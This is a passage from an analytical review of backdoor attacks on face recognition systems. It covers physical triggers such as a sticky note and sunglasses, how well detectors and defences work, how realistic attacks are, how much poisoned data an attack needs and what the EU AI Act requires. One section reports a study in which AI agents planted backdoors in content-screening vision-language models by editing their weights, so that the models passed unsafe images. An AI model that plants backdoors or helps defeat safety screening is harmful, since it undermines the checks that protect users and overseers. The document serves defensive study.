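Digital survival rates can also be a poor guide to commercial products. FIBA's pasted pattern had a survival rate of 21.9% to 26.3% in all 20 systems. When Chen, Shen and colleagues tried printed copies of such patterns on access-control devices, with up to three attempts each, the copies usually failed on one device and always worked on another. Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge that their liveness checks are simple and only sort pictures into live and fake, because they had little access to companies' private data and methods.

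### A sticky note on two different days

The most realistic of the camera tests used a beige sticky note as the trigger for a backdoor in the embedding network. The team took 20 photographs of the note held in a hand at different angles, cropped them, and used software to add the cropped notes to training faces in varied ways. The trigger was therefore implanted digitally, although the photographs showed a real object. In digital tests, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy on faces without the trigger stayed normal.

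The team then put the backdoored MobileFaceNet into the example system and photographed ten people with the note, nine times over two days. This gave more than 50 pairs of different people for each day. The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures in a pair came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days.

The lower figure is more relevant to most attacks, since an insider would normally enrol some time before anyone else tried to get in. The higher figure might apply if an insider and an accomplice visit within the same hour. Both are rough estimates. With 50 independent pairs, the uncertainty around 70% would be about 13 percentage points either way. It is probably larger here because the pairs are drawn from the same ten people, who can form only 45 different pairs.

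Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The liveness check judges each picture separately, and the same pictures went into both comparisons, so the check is unlikely to be the cause and the drop must come mainly from matching.

That also raises a doubt about the 70%. If the note reliably moved every face into one region of the embedding space, people should match across days almost as often as on the same day. Some same-day matches may instead come from the shared room, light and camera. Photographs of the same people without the note would have settled this, but the team reports no such test.

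Still, the sticky note got past the liveness check much more often than the digital patch did. A survival rate of 70% means the check accepted at least 70% of the pictures with the note, compared with 20.5% for the patch. This may be because a real note has natural shadows and a live hand holding it, but a plain beige square is also less conspicuous than one filled with random colours.

The team also tried to make the sticky note fail, and found several ways:

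- holding it so that the hand hid two or more of its sides
- crossing it out with a pen
- drawing over two or more of its sides
- drawing a large circle on it, filled or empty
- squeezing it between the fingers so that the light fell unevenly on its surface

They conclude that the trigger needs clean edges and large areas of beige. They give no success rates for these cases, so a partly covered note may fail every time or only more often. An attacker who knew about the problem could hold the note flat by one corner, but would have to do so in front of the camera without attracting attention.

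## Can defenders detect or remove a backdoor with a physical trigger?

Detectors built for pasted patterns mostly miss backdoors that respond to real objects. Researchers report much better results for several newer face recognition defences, but they tested them only on triggers added by software.

### Four general detectors

Neural Cleanse examines a finished network. If anyone wearing a trigger becomes the target, a small change to any picture should be enough to produce the target's name, whereas producing another person's name should take a much larger change. For each identity $t$, the software looks for the change $v$ that makes the following as small as possible, in simplified form:

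$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i+v,t)+\lambda\|v\|_1$$

The first part is small when the change makes the network identify all $n$ clean pictures as $t$. The second part penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The software then compares the size of the change across all identities. An unusually small change for one identity gives the network a high anomaly score, and a score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

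Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures examine the training data. Both use activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. After a dirty-label attack, some pictures under the target's name show the target, and the rest show other people with the trigger. The network reaches the same name by different routes, so the activations should differ too. Activation Clustering sorts each person's pictures into groups with similar activations and looks for a suspicious group. Spectral Signatures gives each picture the score

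$$s(x)=\big((h(x)-\bar h)\cdot u\big)^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the picture's list of activations, $\bar h$ is the average for all pictures with the same name, and $u$ is the direction in which those activations vary most. The defender deletes the pictures with the highest scores and trains the network again.

STRIP works while the system is in use. It blends each incoming picture with several random clean faces and gives the blends to the network. An ordinary face becomes hard to recognise, so the network should be unsure of its answers. A strong trigger should survive the blending and keep producing the target's name. STRIP measures the uncertainty by the entropy

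$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to person $k$. With ten people, the entropy is 0 if one person gets all the probability and 3.32 if everyone gets an equal share. A low average over the blends raises an alarm.

### How they performed on real objects

Wenger and colleagues ran all four detectors on networks with physical backdoors, using code from the detectors' designers. They tested the six objects that had worked as triggers, with a poison rate of 25% and ten targets per object. They set STRIP's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of clean pictures.

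| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: backdoored networks flagged | Activation Clustering: poison found | Spectral Signatures: poison found | STRIP: triggered pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% | 39% |

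If the team trained one network per target, Neural Cleanse flagged only ten of the 60 networks. A small fixed pattern can reproduce a pasted square, which has the same pixels in every picture, but it is a poor substitute for sunglasses, which cover much of the face and look different from each angle. Neural Cleanse also missed the tattoos, which were small, so the size of the trigger can't be the whole explanation. The detector also had only ten identities to compare, which makes an unusual one harder to pick out.

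Activation Clustering wrongly flagged between 58% and 74% of clean photographs, and it was more likely to flag a clean photograph than a poisoned one. If a defender deleted everything it flagged from a set of 428 clean and 143 poisoned photographs, the poison rate would rise from 25% to between 27% and 43%.

Spectral Signatures found a little over 40% of the poisoned photographs, but deleting those and retraining the network lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. This is because about 80 of the 143 poisoned photographs would remain and still make up at least 16% of the training data. The same team had found that 15% to 25% was enough for a successful attack.

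STRIP failed because real objects faded when it blended the pictures. According to Wenger and colleagues, STRIP works best on distinctive patterns with very bright pixels, which stay visible under another image. The results broadly fit this explanation, since STRIP caught large sunglasses most often and the thin tattoo outline least often. One-to-one backdoors might be even harder for STRIP to detect, because they also depend on the impostor's face, which blending obscures.

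### Do real objects explain the failures?

To explain why the two data-based detectors failed, the team measured the correlation between the activations for clean faces and those for faces with real objects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly. The correlation ranged from 0.33 for sunglasses to 0.74 for the filled-in tattoo in the last fully connected layer, and from 0.60 to 0.86 in the last convolutional layer, which comes earlier. According to the team, the activations are correlated because real objects resemble things that already appear in clean pictures, whereas digital patterns do not.

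The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. According to the caption, these results come from a network with a sunglasses backdoor. If that is right, sunglasses were the only trigger in the comparison, and they had the lowest correlation. The high correlations for tattoos and stickers would then show only that objects the network had not learned as triggers had little effect on it. The team also does not give a correlation for a pasted pattern.

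The high poison rate may also have caused some of the failures. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for a minority of odd pictures under one name, and Unnervik and Marcel (2022) note in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* that such methods rely on assumptions such as a maximum poison rate. In this test, roughly three quarters of the pictures under the target's name were poisoned, so the genuine photographs were the minority. Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on pasted sunglasses and bandanas but do not report running the detectors on those networks. Without that comparison, the test doesn't show how much of the detectors' failure was due to the use of real objects.

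### What the defender has to work with

The choice of defence depends on what the defender can examine.

| The defender has | Example | Possible methods |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | A company that trains its own network on collected photographs | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, removing identities learned unusually fast |
| The finished network and some clean pictures | A company that downloads a network | Neural Cleanse, searching for accessories that act as triggers, pruning |
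| Only the camera pictures and the network's outputs | A customer of an online service | STRIP, comparing two networks, asking other models to inspect the pictures |

Many of these methods need a network that outputs names. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven detection methods, including all four that Wenger's team tested. Only the paper's own method had been tested on open-set recognition.

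### Removing the identities a network learns fastest

In the 2026 version of their study of complete systems, Le Roux and colleagues propose Early Identity Pruning, a defence for matching networks. They noticed that a network trained from scratch usually learns to match faces that carry a trigger sooner than it learns to match ordinary people. The defence uses this difference in timing to find the poisoned identity.

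During training, the software records how often the network predicts each person's name correctly. Every 500 batches of photographs, it deletes the person with the highest accuracy from the training data and resets the counts, stopping once it has removed ten people. (The printed algorithm selects the lowest accuracy, which contradicts the description and is presumably a misprint.) Nine of the ten have nothing to do with the backdoor, but the dataset contains thousands of people, so removing them does little harm.

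The team tested this on five types of network. With the poisoned identity gone, the attack success rate fell to zero by batch 3,000 in all five, and the networks recognised ordinary faces about as well as normally trained ones.

Le Roux and colleagues suggest that a simple patch is easier to learn than the fine details of a face. The number of poisoned pictures probably matters too. Their main experiments used a 5% poison rate, so at least 5% of all the photographs were labelled as one person, while thousands of other people shared the rest. A defender could find such a target before training by counting each person's photographs. The team recommends using datasets with many identities and limiting the number of photographs per person, because the attack failed at very low poison rates.

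An attacker could evade both measures by spreading the poisoned photographs over many names, since shuffled names still produced a working all-to-one backdoor in the same study. No single identity would then have too many photographs or be unusually easy to learn. The team did not test Early Identity Pruning against this attack.

It is also doubtful whether the defence would work when an attacker trains a clean network further on poisoned data, as Le Roux and colleagues did in their attacks. The defence was tested on networks trained from scratch, where every identity starts with low accuracy and the poisoned identity's accuracy rises faster than the others. A clean network already recognises most people in its training data. If it keeps its classification layer, ordinary identities start with high accuracy, while the target starts with low accuracy because the network still recognises the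 people in the poisoned images as themselves. The defence would then probably delete ordinary identities first.

Once the network had learned the trigger, its accuracy on the target might be near 100%, but so might its accuracy on many other people. A new classification layer might not solve this, because the existing embeddings separate people well and the network could learn all their names quickly. A better signal might be an identity whose accuracy starts unusually low and then jumps. This would need its own test, since identities with difficult or badly labelled photographs could also start low.

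The reported tests of the defence do not use a real object as the trigger either, although the same team's sticky-note backdoor would have been a natural choice. A network might learn a note photographed at different angles more slowly than a patch with fixed pixels, which would make the poisoned identity harder to spot.

### Searching a finished network for accessories

Raj and colleagues designed a search for natural triggers in a network whose training data the defender can't see. The search requires clean face images but no poisoned ones.

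The method starts much like Neural Cleanse. For a suspected target, the software computes an artificial pattern that makes the network identify clean faces as that person. It penalises large patterns and also sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes solid shapes more likely. The pattern may look nothing like a real object, but it indicates the trigger's position and approximate colours.

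The software then compares the pattern with pictures of sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches. It finds the position and size at which each accessory best matches the pattern, pastes the accessory there on clean faces, and measures how often the network identifies them as the target. Finally, it ranks the accessories by that rate.

The team tested the search on 50 networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The collection held 50 similar accessories but not the exact ones used in the attacks. For 74% of the networks, one of the five highest-ranked accessories had the same type and colour as the real trigger. The rate was 56% for a brute-force search, which pasted every accessory at many positions and sizes. When the team added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the rates fell to 68% with the artificial pattern and 38% with brute force, so the pattern helped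 more with more objects to search.

The search often found a working trigger even when it did not identify the original one. In 92% of the networks, it found an accessory that produced the target's name more than 80% of the time, compared with 82% of the networks for brute force. A defender who only wants to know whether an accessory can fool the network may gain little from the more complicated search.

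The guided search had a larger advantage over brute force for ten backdoors that needed two accessories at once, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie. It found a combination that worked more than 80% of the time in eight of the ten networks, while brute force found one in a single network. The guided search identified the original accessories in only two networks, and brute force did so in none.

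These figures assume that the defender already knows the network has a backdoor and which person is the target. To find out whether a network has a backdoor, the software repeats the search for every person and flags the network if any accessory succeeds more than 80% of the time. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, this caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. (The 94% may be an average, since a single run on ten networks can't give that figure.) At these rates, if one network in 100 had a backdoor, about one in 50 flagged networks would have one.

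Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors. This is reasonable, because a network that identifies almost anybody in a certain hat as the same person is unsafe even if nobody planned it. But a buyer who rejected every flagged network would reject half of the clean ones.

The researchers used software to add both the attackers' and the defender's accessories. If the attacker had poisoned the data with photographs of people wearing real sunglasses, the search would work only if a pasted picture could set off a backdoor learned from the real object. The studies of pasted and real triggers tested the opposite, whether a real object could set off a backdoor learned from pasted pictures. A pasted picture seems likely to work when the real object is large and simple, but experiments with the search have not yet shown this.

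### Looking for unusual weights

Unnervik and Marcel look for backdoors in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They train many clean networks on the same data, learn what the weights of those networks normally look like, and treat a network with unusual weights as suspicious.

They studied one layer of FaceNet, a table of 512 by 1,792 weights. They split this table into lists, either by row or by column, and used a standard compression method to shorten them. They then described the lists from 18 clean networks with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. The mixture gives a new network, with lists $x_1$ to $x_m$, the probability

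$$\prod_{j=1}^{m}\;\sum_i \omega_i\,\mathcal N(x_j;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

where distribution $i$ has share $\omega_i$, centre $\mu_i$ and spread $\Sigma_i$. A low value means that the weights look unlike those of the clean networks.

The test used 12 other clean networks and 22 backdoored ones. Each backdoor let one impostor pass as one victim. The triggers were pasted onto the images and included a small eyebrow, a large flower, a white square and a checkerboard. Every clean network scored higher than every backdoored one. The detector doesn't need to reproduce the trigger, so in principle it could also find a backdoor that responds to a real object.

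The perfect separation may be partly due to how the networks were built. All of them started from the same pretrained weights, and the team retrained only the last layers, which keeps the clean networks similar to one another. A network from an unknown supplier might have started from different weights and look unusual even without a backdoor. The team also gave extra importance to the impostor and victim during training. If they did not do something similar for the clean networks, the detector may have responded to that difference as well as to the trigger.

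The method also requires the clean training data and enough computing power to train many networks. It could suit a company that owns a clean dataset and hires a contractor to train the network. It would not help if the company's data was already poisoned, because the reference networks would learn the same backdoor. Unnervik and Marcel also acknowledge that a defender wouldn't know which layer to examine.

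### Pruning away the backdoor

An owner who finds a backdoor still has a network that can't be trusted. *Fine-Pruning* is a method for removing the backdoor without training a new network from scratch. It deletes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean pictures, since the backdoor may use them, and then trains the remaining network further on clean pictures.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduces Chen, Liu and colleagues' attack by pasting sunglasses onto pictures of 180 people, so it doesn't test the defense against sunglasses that someone is actually wearing. Before pruning, the network identified 97.8% of clean faces and the attack always worked.

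Wenger and colleagues excluded the method from their comparison because it needs a trusted set of clean pictures, which they assumed the defender did not have. That assumption is strict for a small office, which could photograph its staff again. A more basic problem is that real objects used as triggers may activate many of the same neurons as ordinary faces. If so, deleting inactive neurons would leave much of the backdoor in place, and the defence would depend on the further training.

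### Comparing the outputs of two networks

Unnervik and colleagues run every picture through two face recognition networks and check whether they agree. A trigger that works on one network should have no special effect on the other.

Two networks usually produce embeddings that can't be compared directly, even for the same face. The team therefore trains a simple translator:

$$e_{\text{translated}}=We_{\text{probe}}+c$$

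Here $e_{\text{probe}}$ is one network's embedding, and training chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ so that the result points in the same direction as the other network's embedding. About 13,000 unlabelled face pictures are enough, and the defender doesn't need to see inside either network. If the cosine between the two embeddings falls below a threshold, the system flags the picture.

The team tested backdoored versions of FaceNet, each paired with a clean FaceNet, the off-the-shelf network InsightFace, or another backdoored FaceNet. The team added the triggers digitally, and each backdoor worked for one impostor and one victim. The table shows how many triggered pictures each pair missed at two thresholds, with ranges covering translation in both directions.

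| Trigger | Second network | Missed when 1% of clean pictures raise an alarm | Missed when 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large checkerboard | Clean FaceNet | 0.6–1.5% | 0% |
| Large checkerboard | InsightFace | 36.6–49.3% | 1.9–12.8% |
| Large checkerboard | Backdoored FaceNet | 31.2% | 2.0% |
| Small square | Clean FaceNet | 11.1–13.2% | 4.2–4.4% |
| Small square | InsightFace | 32.4–33.2% | 4.9–6.6% |
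| Small square | Backdoored FaceNet | 12.2% | 3.6% |

The stricter threshold misses few attacks, but it stops one ordinary user in 20. It also raises more false alarms when a face is partly covered. When neither network had a backdoor, it still flagged 13% to 31% of pictures with a trigger. Real sunglasses might cause similar disagreements between clean networks. The looser threshold reduced these false alarms to between 0% and 4%, but with it the pairs of networks missed 22% of triggered pictures on average.

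The method worked even when both networks had backdoors, provided that the backdoors differed, which contradicts Le Roux and colleagues' objection that it needs at least one network known to be clean. An attacker would have to put the same backdoor into both networks to make them agree. Unnervik and colleagues consider this difficult because the networks can come from different suppliers. But two suppliers may train on the same public dataset, and poison in that dataset could give both networks the same backdoor. For the checkerboard, detection worked best with two FaceNets trained on the same dataset, but this pairing is also the most exposed to shared poison. Pairing networks trained on different data reduces that risk but, on these results, misses more attacks.

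Le Roux and colleagues also expect the method to work against all-to-one attacks, but they did not test this. Their reasoning is sound, because the backdoored network would move every triggered face to one region, while a clean network would still tell the wearers apart. Running two networks roughly doubles the computation for each face, which matters more on a door lock than in a data centre.

### Asking vision-language models to inspect the picture

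*From Detection to Correction* describes TrueBiometric, a 2025 system that checks each picture with five vision-language models, which can describe images in words. All five get the same prompt to look for patches, stickers, artificial make-up and other suspicious details. If at least three report a problem, the system treats the picture as poisoned. It can screen both training data and pictures from the camera.

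The team tested it on 100 pictures each from PubFig and LFW. Of these, 27 had triggers added by software, including the digital cosmetics of *MakeupAttack*. The vote caught all 27. It wrongly flagged five of 90 clean pictures from PubFig and one of 83 from LFW. The sample is small, so even a system that missed 5% of triggers would have about a one-in-four chance of catching all 27.

The vote did not improve on the best model, GPT-4.1, which made no mistakes on either collection. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 30% of the poisoned PubFig pictures and flagged 48% of the clean ones. Voting keeps a defender from relying on one bad model, but here it also added false alarms.

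The request was for hats or glasses that "appear digitally inserted or inconsistent". That wording is sensible for finding pasted accessories, but it would not single out a genuine photograph of someone in ordinary sunglasses. Better models would not help, because nothing in the photograph is fake. If the models flagged all accessories, they would also flag many legitimate users. Dirty-label poison still has a visible clue, since the photographs under the target's name show other people, but a model that sees one picture at a time can't detect it.

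### Correcting a picture with noise

TrueBiometric also tries to neutralise the trigger, so that a flagged picture need not be thrown away. It changes the pixels in small steps:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\text{Proj}\Big(x^{(k)}-\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step of size $\alpha$ makes the picture look more like person $y$ to a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and "Proj" keeps the total change within a limit. The team reports that the procedure restored the correct name for every poisoned picture.

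We can conclude little about security from this result, because the procedure sets $y$ to the correct name and uses a classifier trained only on clean data. A face recognition system at a door has to determine the correct name. If it used the name the visitor claimed, the same procedure could make an impostor's picture match the victim. And a defender with a reliable clean classifier could use it for recognition instead of the backdoored network.

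The limit also allowed a colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to move by 139 in the PubFig pictures and 169 in the LFW pictures, far above the limit of 16 that Dao and colleagues needed for their clean-label attack. Changes that large could probably get almost any face recognised as almost anyone, whether or not they removed the trigger.

The correction might still help to clean training data whose labels are known to be correct. It would make a dirty-label attack worse, because it would push a stranger's photograph further towards the target's name.

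### Trying on real accessories

A defender could also test a system by photographing a few colleagues in various hats, glasses and scarves, and checking whether it gives different people the same name. This test would exploit accidental activation, which Wenger and colleagues describe as a particular weakness of physical backdoors. Objects that resemble the trigger can set off the backdoor, as hats did with their bandana backdoor, and make the owner suspicious.

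In an open-set system, the operator could compare photographs of pairs of different people wearing the same object, then repeat the comparison with the same people not wearing it. A much higher rate of false matches with the object would suggest a backdoor, even if the operator didn't know the intended target. The test needs no access to the network or its training data. It uses the same camera and liveness check an attacker would face, but the liveness check might hide a backdoor by rejecting the object first.

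Large sunglasses can make people look more alike to a clean network, so a rise in false matches would not prove that somebody had planted a backdoor. Trying the same photographs on a second network would help show which explanation is right. The test would also miss a one-to-one backdoor unless the right impostor took part, and it could miss a backdoor if the attacker had trained the network to ignore objects that resemble the trigger.

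## How realistic is the threat to a deployed system?

A backdoor is a realistic threat to a company that gets its networks or training data from others, but a much smaller one to a company that faces only an outsider trying to get through a particular door. Researchers disagree about the threat largely because they have different attackers in mind.

### Three assessments

Wenger and colleagues call physical backdoors a "serious real-world threat". Their best argument is that a digital trigger works only if the attacker can edit the picture between the camera and the network, which few people can do, whereas anyone can put on sunglasses. Their attacker also needs no knowledge of the network or control over its training. They add that many large technology companies rely on crowdworkers to collect and clean data, so the dishonest crowdworker in their experiment is plausible. But someone still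 has to get the poisoned photographs into the training data, which the study assumes has already happened.

Chen, Shen and colleagues, who developed FIBA, object to that assumption. They call attacks that manipulate the training data "far from feasible", since attackers often know little about the system and rarely have access to its data. Their objection is strongest when the attacker is a burglar who wants to enter one office. The burglar would have to learn who made the door's software and where the maker got its photographs, then poison those photographs before the maker trained the network, perhaps years before the break-in.

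Le Roux and colleagues, several of whom work for Thales, a company that sells biometric systems, consider the threat from the developer's side. A complete system contains several networks, and developers often outsource the data collection or the training, or start with somebody else's network. An attacker who compromises one supplier may reach all of that supplier's customers. The risk also grows with the number of suppliers. If a system used three networks from three independent suppliers, each with a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one bad network would be $1-0.99^3$, or about 3%.

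This answers much of the objection, because an attacker can poison a supplier first and look for buildings that use its product later. Lack of knowledge is also a smaller obstacle than lack of access, since Chen, Liu and colleagues planted their backdoors without knowing anything about the network or the other training images. "Far from feasible" fairly describes an attack by someone who has chosen the building in advance and has no contacts at the developer, but it is too strong for an attacker who already works in the supply chain.

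### What each route requires

| Route | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs scraped from the web | Which photographs developers will collect | Enough of those photographs |
| Crowdworkers or a data team | What reviewers will accept | One worker's contributions, including the labels |
| A downloadable network | What kind of product might use it | The published file, and a way to get developers to choose it |
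| A dishonest supplier | Little beyond its own product | The data, the training and the finished network |
| An insider at enrolment | For FIBA, how to compute a pattern on public networks | One enrolment and a printed pattern |

Scraped photographs are open to the largest number of attackers. Le Roux and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which examined datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change the pictures that later users download. For two large general image collections, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures. Le Roux and colleagues' own attack failed at that rate, so an attacker targeting a matching network would probably have to buy more.

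With a face dataset of this kind, the buyer of a domain would control the pictures but not the names listed beside them, so the poisoned pictures would be spread over whichever people had pictures on that domain. An all-to-one attack might still work, because an experiment with shuffled names also produced one, but that experiment did not test such low poison rates.

Chen, Liu and colleagues imagine a single insider on a company's data-collection team who slips a few dozen poisoned pictures into a badge system's training set. But many recognition products arrive already trained, and the customer only enrols its staff. A dishonest photographer there could corrupt the enrolment records but would have no training data to poison, so the insider would have to work for the developer or one of its contractors.

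An attacker who publishes a backdoored network has more freedom, because they can train it in any way, test it with real objects and release it only once the backdoor works. A developer can also put a face-matching network straight into a product, without further training that might weaken the backdoor. But it is hard to get a serious developer to choose an unknown network over an established one. The attacker might give the network a name close to that of a popular one, or break into the account that distributes the popular one.

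A dishonest supplier faces the fewest technical obstacles. It can plant backdoors that require control of training, such as the Master Key, and a customer who receives a finished device can't inspect the training data. The supplier also has the most to lose if anyone finds out, so an employee acting alone may be more likely to be responsible than the company.

An all-to-one attack needs an insider whichever route the attacker takes. An attacker with an insider may not need to poison anything, because FIBA works on unaltered networks. Le Roux and colleagues say FIBA's patterns could substitute for a backdoored network but are larger and more conspicuous than backdoor triggers. Poisoning is worth the extra trouble mainly to an attacker who wants an inconspicuous trigger or access to many sites.

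Chen, Shen and colleagues give the example of a student who registers a disguised face through a university's app and sells the pattern to others. They note that some commercial products let people enrol or update their own pictures. The student would take a considerable risk, though, because the system would record every buyer's entry under the student's name.

### How many photographs an attacker needs

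The next table compares the smallest effective doses in several studies and includes one failure. The counts for Le Roux and colleagues assume that their dataset, MS1MV2, was its usual size of about 5.8 million photographs of some 85,000 people.

| Study and trigger | Poisoned images | Share of the training data | Share of the target's images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, pasted glasses | 57 | just under 0.01% | about 11% | about 90% |
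| Wenger and colleagues, six real objects | 143 | 25% | about 77% | 98–100% on VGG16 |
| Xue and colleagues, real black square | 50 | about 0.5% | 33% | 90% in the complex scene |
| Dao and colleagues' later version, real sunglasses | 30 | under 0.3% | not comparable, since every label is correct | 95–99% for one pair of people |
| Le Roux and colleagues, pasted patch | about 2,900 | 0.05% | about 98% | 99.5–100% |
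| Le Roux and colleagues, pasted patch | about 580 | 0.01% | about 90% | 0.4–4.2% |

No single column in the table predicts success. Chen, Liu and colleagues succeeded with 57 images, while Le Roux and colleagues failed with about ten times as many, even though the images made up almost the same share of the data. The attacker's share of the target's images doesn't predict success either, because the failed attack supplied about nine in ten of them.

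The average person in MS1MV2 has about 68 photographs, so a defender might notice a target with nearly 3,000. If the developer allowed at most 500 photographs per person, an attacker using one name could poison less than 0.009% of the data, which is below the rate at which the attack failed. This supports Le Roux and colleagues' advice to set such a limit.

Chen, Liu and colleagues' figure of 57 images among 600,000 needs another correction. Some people in their dataset had far more pictures than others, so in each round of training they drew 90 images per person, 115,470 in all. If the target has $c$ genuine pictures, the average number of poisoned images in a round is

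$$90\times\frac{57}{57+c}$$

The person with the fewest pictures had about 100. For a target with that many, about 33 of the 90 images would be poisoned, or 0.028% of the round, which is three times the overall share of 57 in 600,000. For a target with the average of about 470 pictures, about ten images would be poisoned, or 0.0085%, slightly less than the overall share. The resampling therefore favours the attacker only when the target has fewer than about 410 genuine pictures. An attacker who can choose among several targets would do best to pick the one with the fewest pictures.

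### Poisoned downloads and agents that edit weights

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. This evidence makes attacks through downloaded models look easier, although it comes from outside face recognition. Developers of face recognition software also use datasets and model files made by strangers, but the study describes a different kind of harm.

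An attacker may not need to train anything. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors by editing a network's weights directly. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the agents and prohibited training and automated search. Each agent worked offline with a few sample pictures and tools for changing weights. It could submit its edits to a scoring program, which tested them on pictures the agent couldn't examine.

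The targets were five vision-language models, three that screen images for unsafe content and two that answer questions about text in images. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run, but the other seven produced working backdoors for less than $30 each. On standard test sets, the triggers made the screening models pass unsafe images 93% to 100% of the time and made the text-reading models give the attacker's answer 78% to 100% of the time. Performance on ordinary images barely changed. In the screening models, the agents altered at most 0.023% of the weights, and no run on those models took much more than two hours.

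Dabholkar and colleagues added their triggers in software, changing each colour value by at most four levels on a scale from 0 to 255. They did not test a physical trigger or a face matcher. Camera noise and face alignment would probably destroy such a faint pattern. In one text-reading model, the trigger also worked less reliably on tall images, producing exactly the attacker's answer for every receipt of ordinary proportions but for only 55% of those two to three times as tall as they were wide. An edit that responded to real sunglasses would have the harder task of detecting an object that looks different from every angle.

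However, one of the agents' solutions would suit a face matcher. The Mythos agent changed the image-processing part of a screening model called ShieldGemma 2 so that any picture with the trigger produced the same internal description as a blank grey image. Nobody has reported trying this on a face matcher, but it would give everyone with the trigger nearly the same embedding, which is all an all-to-one attack needs.

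Editing weights by hand is an older idea. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) credits Dumford and Scheirer in 2020 and Hong and colleagues in 2022 with planting backdoors in image classifiers this way, and Dumford and Scheirer used face recognition as their example. The attack now takes less skill because an attacker can describe the goal in ordinary language. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) compares five language models as editors under stricter rules that prevent the editor from running the target network or using examples of its task.

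The same ability may help defenders. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to the weights and asked whether anyone had edited them. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones, but the test covered only a handful of models. The agent found the edits partly because they stood out from the smooth pattern of the surrounding weights. Poisoned training data changes many weights slightly and may not leave such clear marks. An attacker could also tell the editing agent to hide its traces.

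Compressing the network is a less dependable defence. Developers often store weights with fewer digits so that a network fits on a small device, such as a door lock. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that this either leaves the backdoor working or ruins the model. In their results, however, one screening model lost its backdoor at the stronger of two compression levels and still matched the original's output on 98% of clean inputs. At the weaker level, the same model stopped giving usable answers.

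### Known incidents and the lack of them

The papers on both sides of the dispute, including the 2026 version of Le Roux and colleagues' study, cite no case of a criminal using a backdoor against a deployed face-recognition product. In the nearest example, Chen, Shen and colleagues ran their own FIBA tests on commercial products and reported the results to the vendors.

How much this silence means depends on how often an attack would come to light. If each attack had an independent chance $q$ of being discovered and made public, the chance of hearing nothing after $n$ attacks would be

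$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1%, a hundred attacks would produce no public report about 37% of the time. If $q$ is 20%, a hundred attacks would almost certainly produce at least one, and even 14 attacks would produce none only about 4% of the time.

There are good reasons to think $q$ is low. After an all-to-one attack, the door's log shows an ordinary entry by an enrolled employee. If somebody notices the wrong name, it looks like one of the false matches that every system makes. Most operators can't examine the network they bought, and a vendor that found a backdoor might prefer to replace the network quietly.

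Attacks may also be rare, because borrowing a badge, following an employee through the door or holding up a photograph all take less preparation than poisoning a dataset. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody has planted such a backdoor, and it gives no reason to think that many people have. An audit of the most widely downloaded face networks and datasets would be more informative, because it would not depend on a victim noticing an intruder.

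### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions this kind of attack. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. A developer can't meet the requirement on pre-trained components by checking only its own photographs.

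These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics among the uses with the 2027 date.

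Not all face recognition counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. In the 2024 text, Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search for faces in a crowd. It exempts systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A phone that checks its owner's face or a door that compares a visitor with the photograph linked to a badge would normally be exempt. The cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 may therefore not cover many of the systems that a person wearing trigger sunglasses would try to fool.

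Developers of the systems the Act does cover have little detailed guidance so far. A system that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply, but European Parliament Research reports that only one of these standards, on how organisations manage quality, had appeared by October 2026. The others were still in development.

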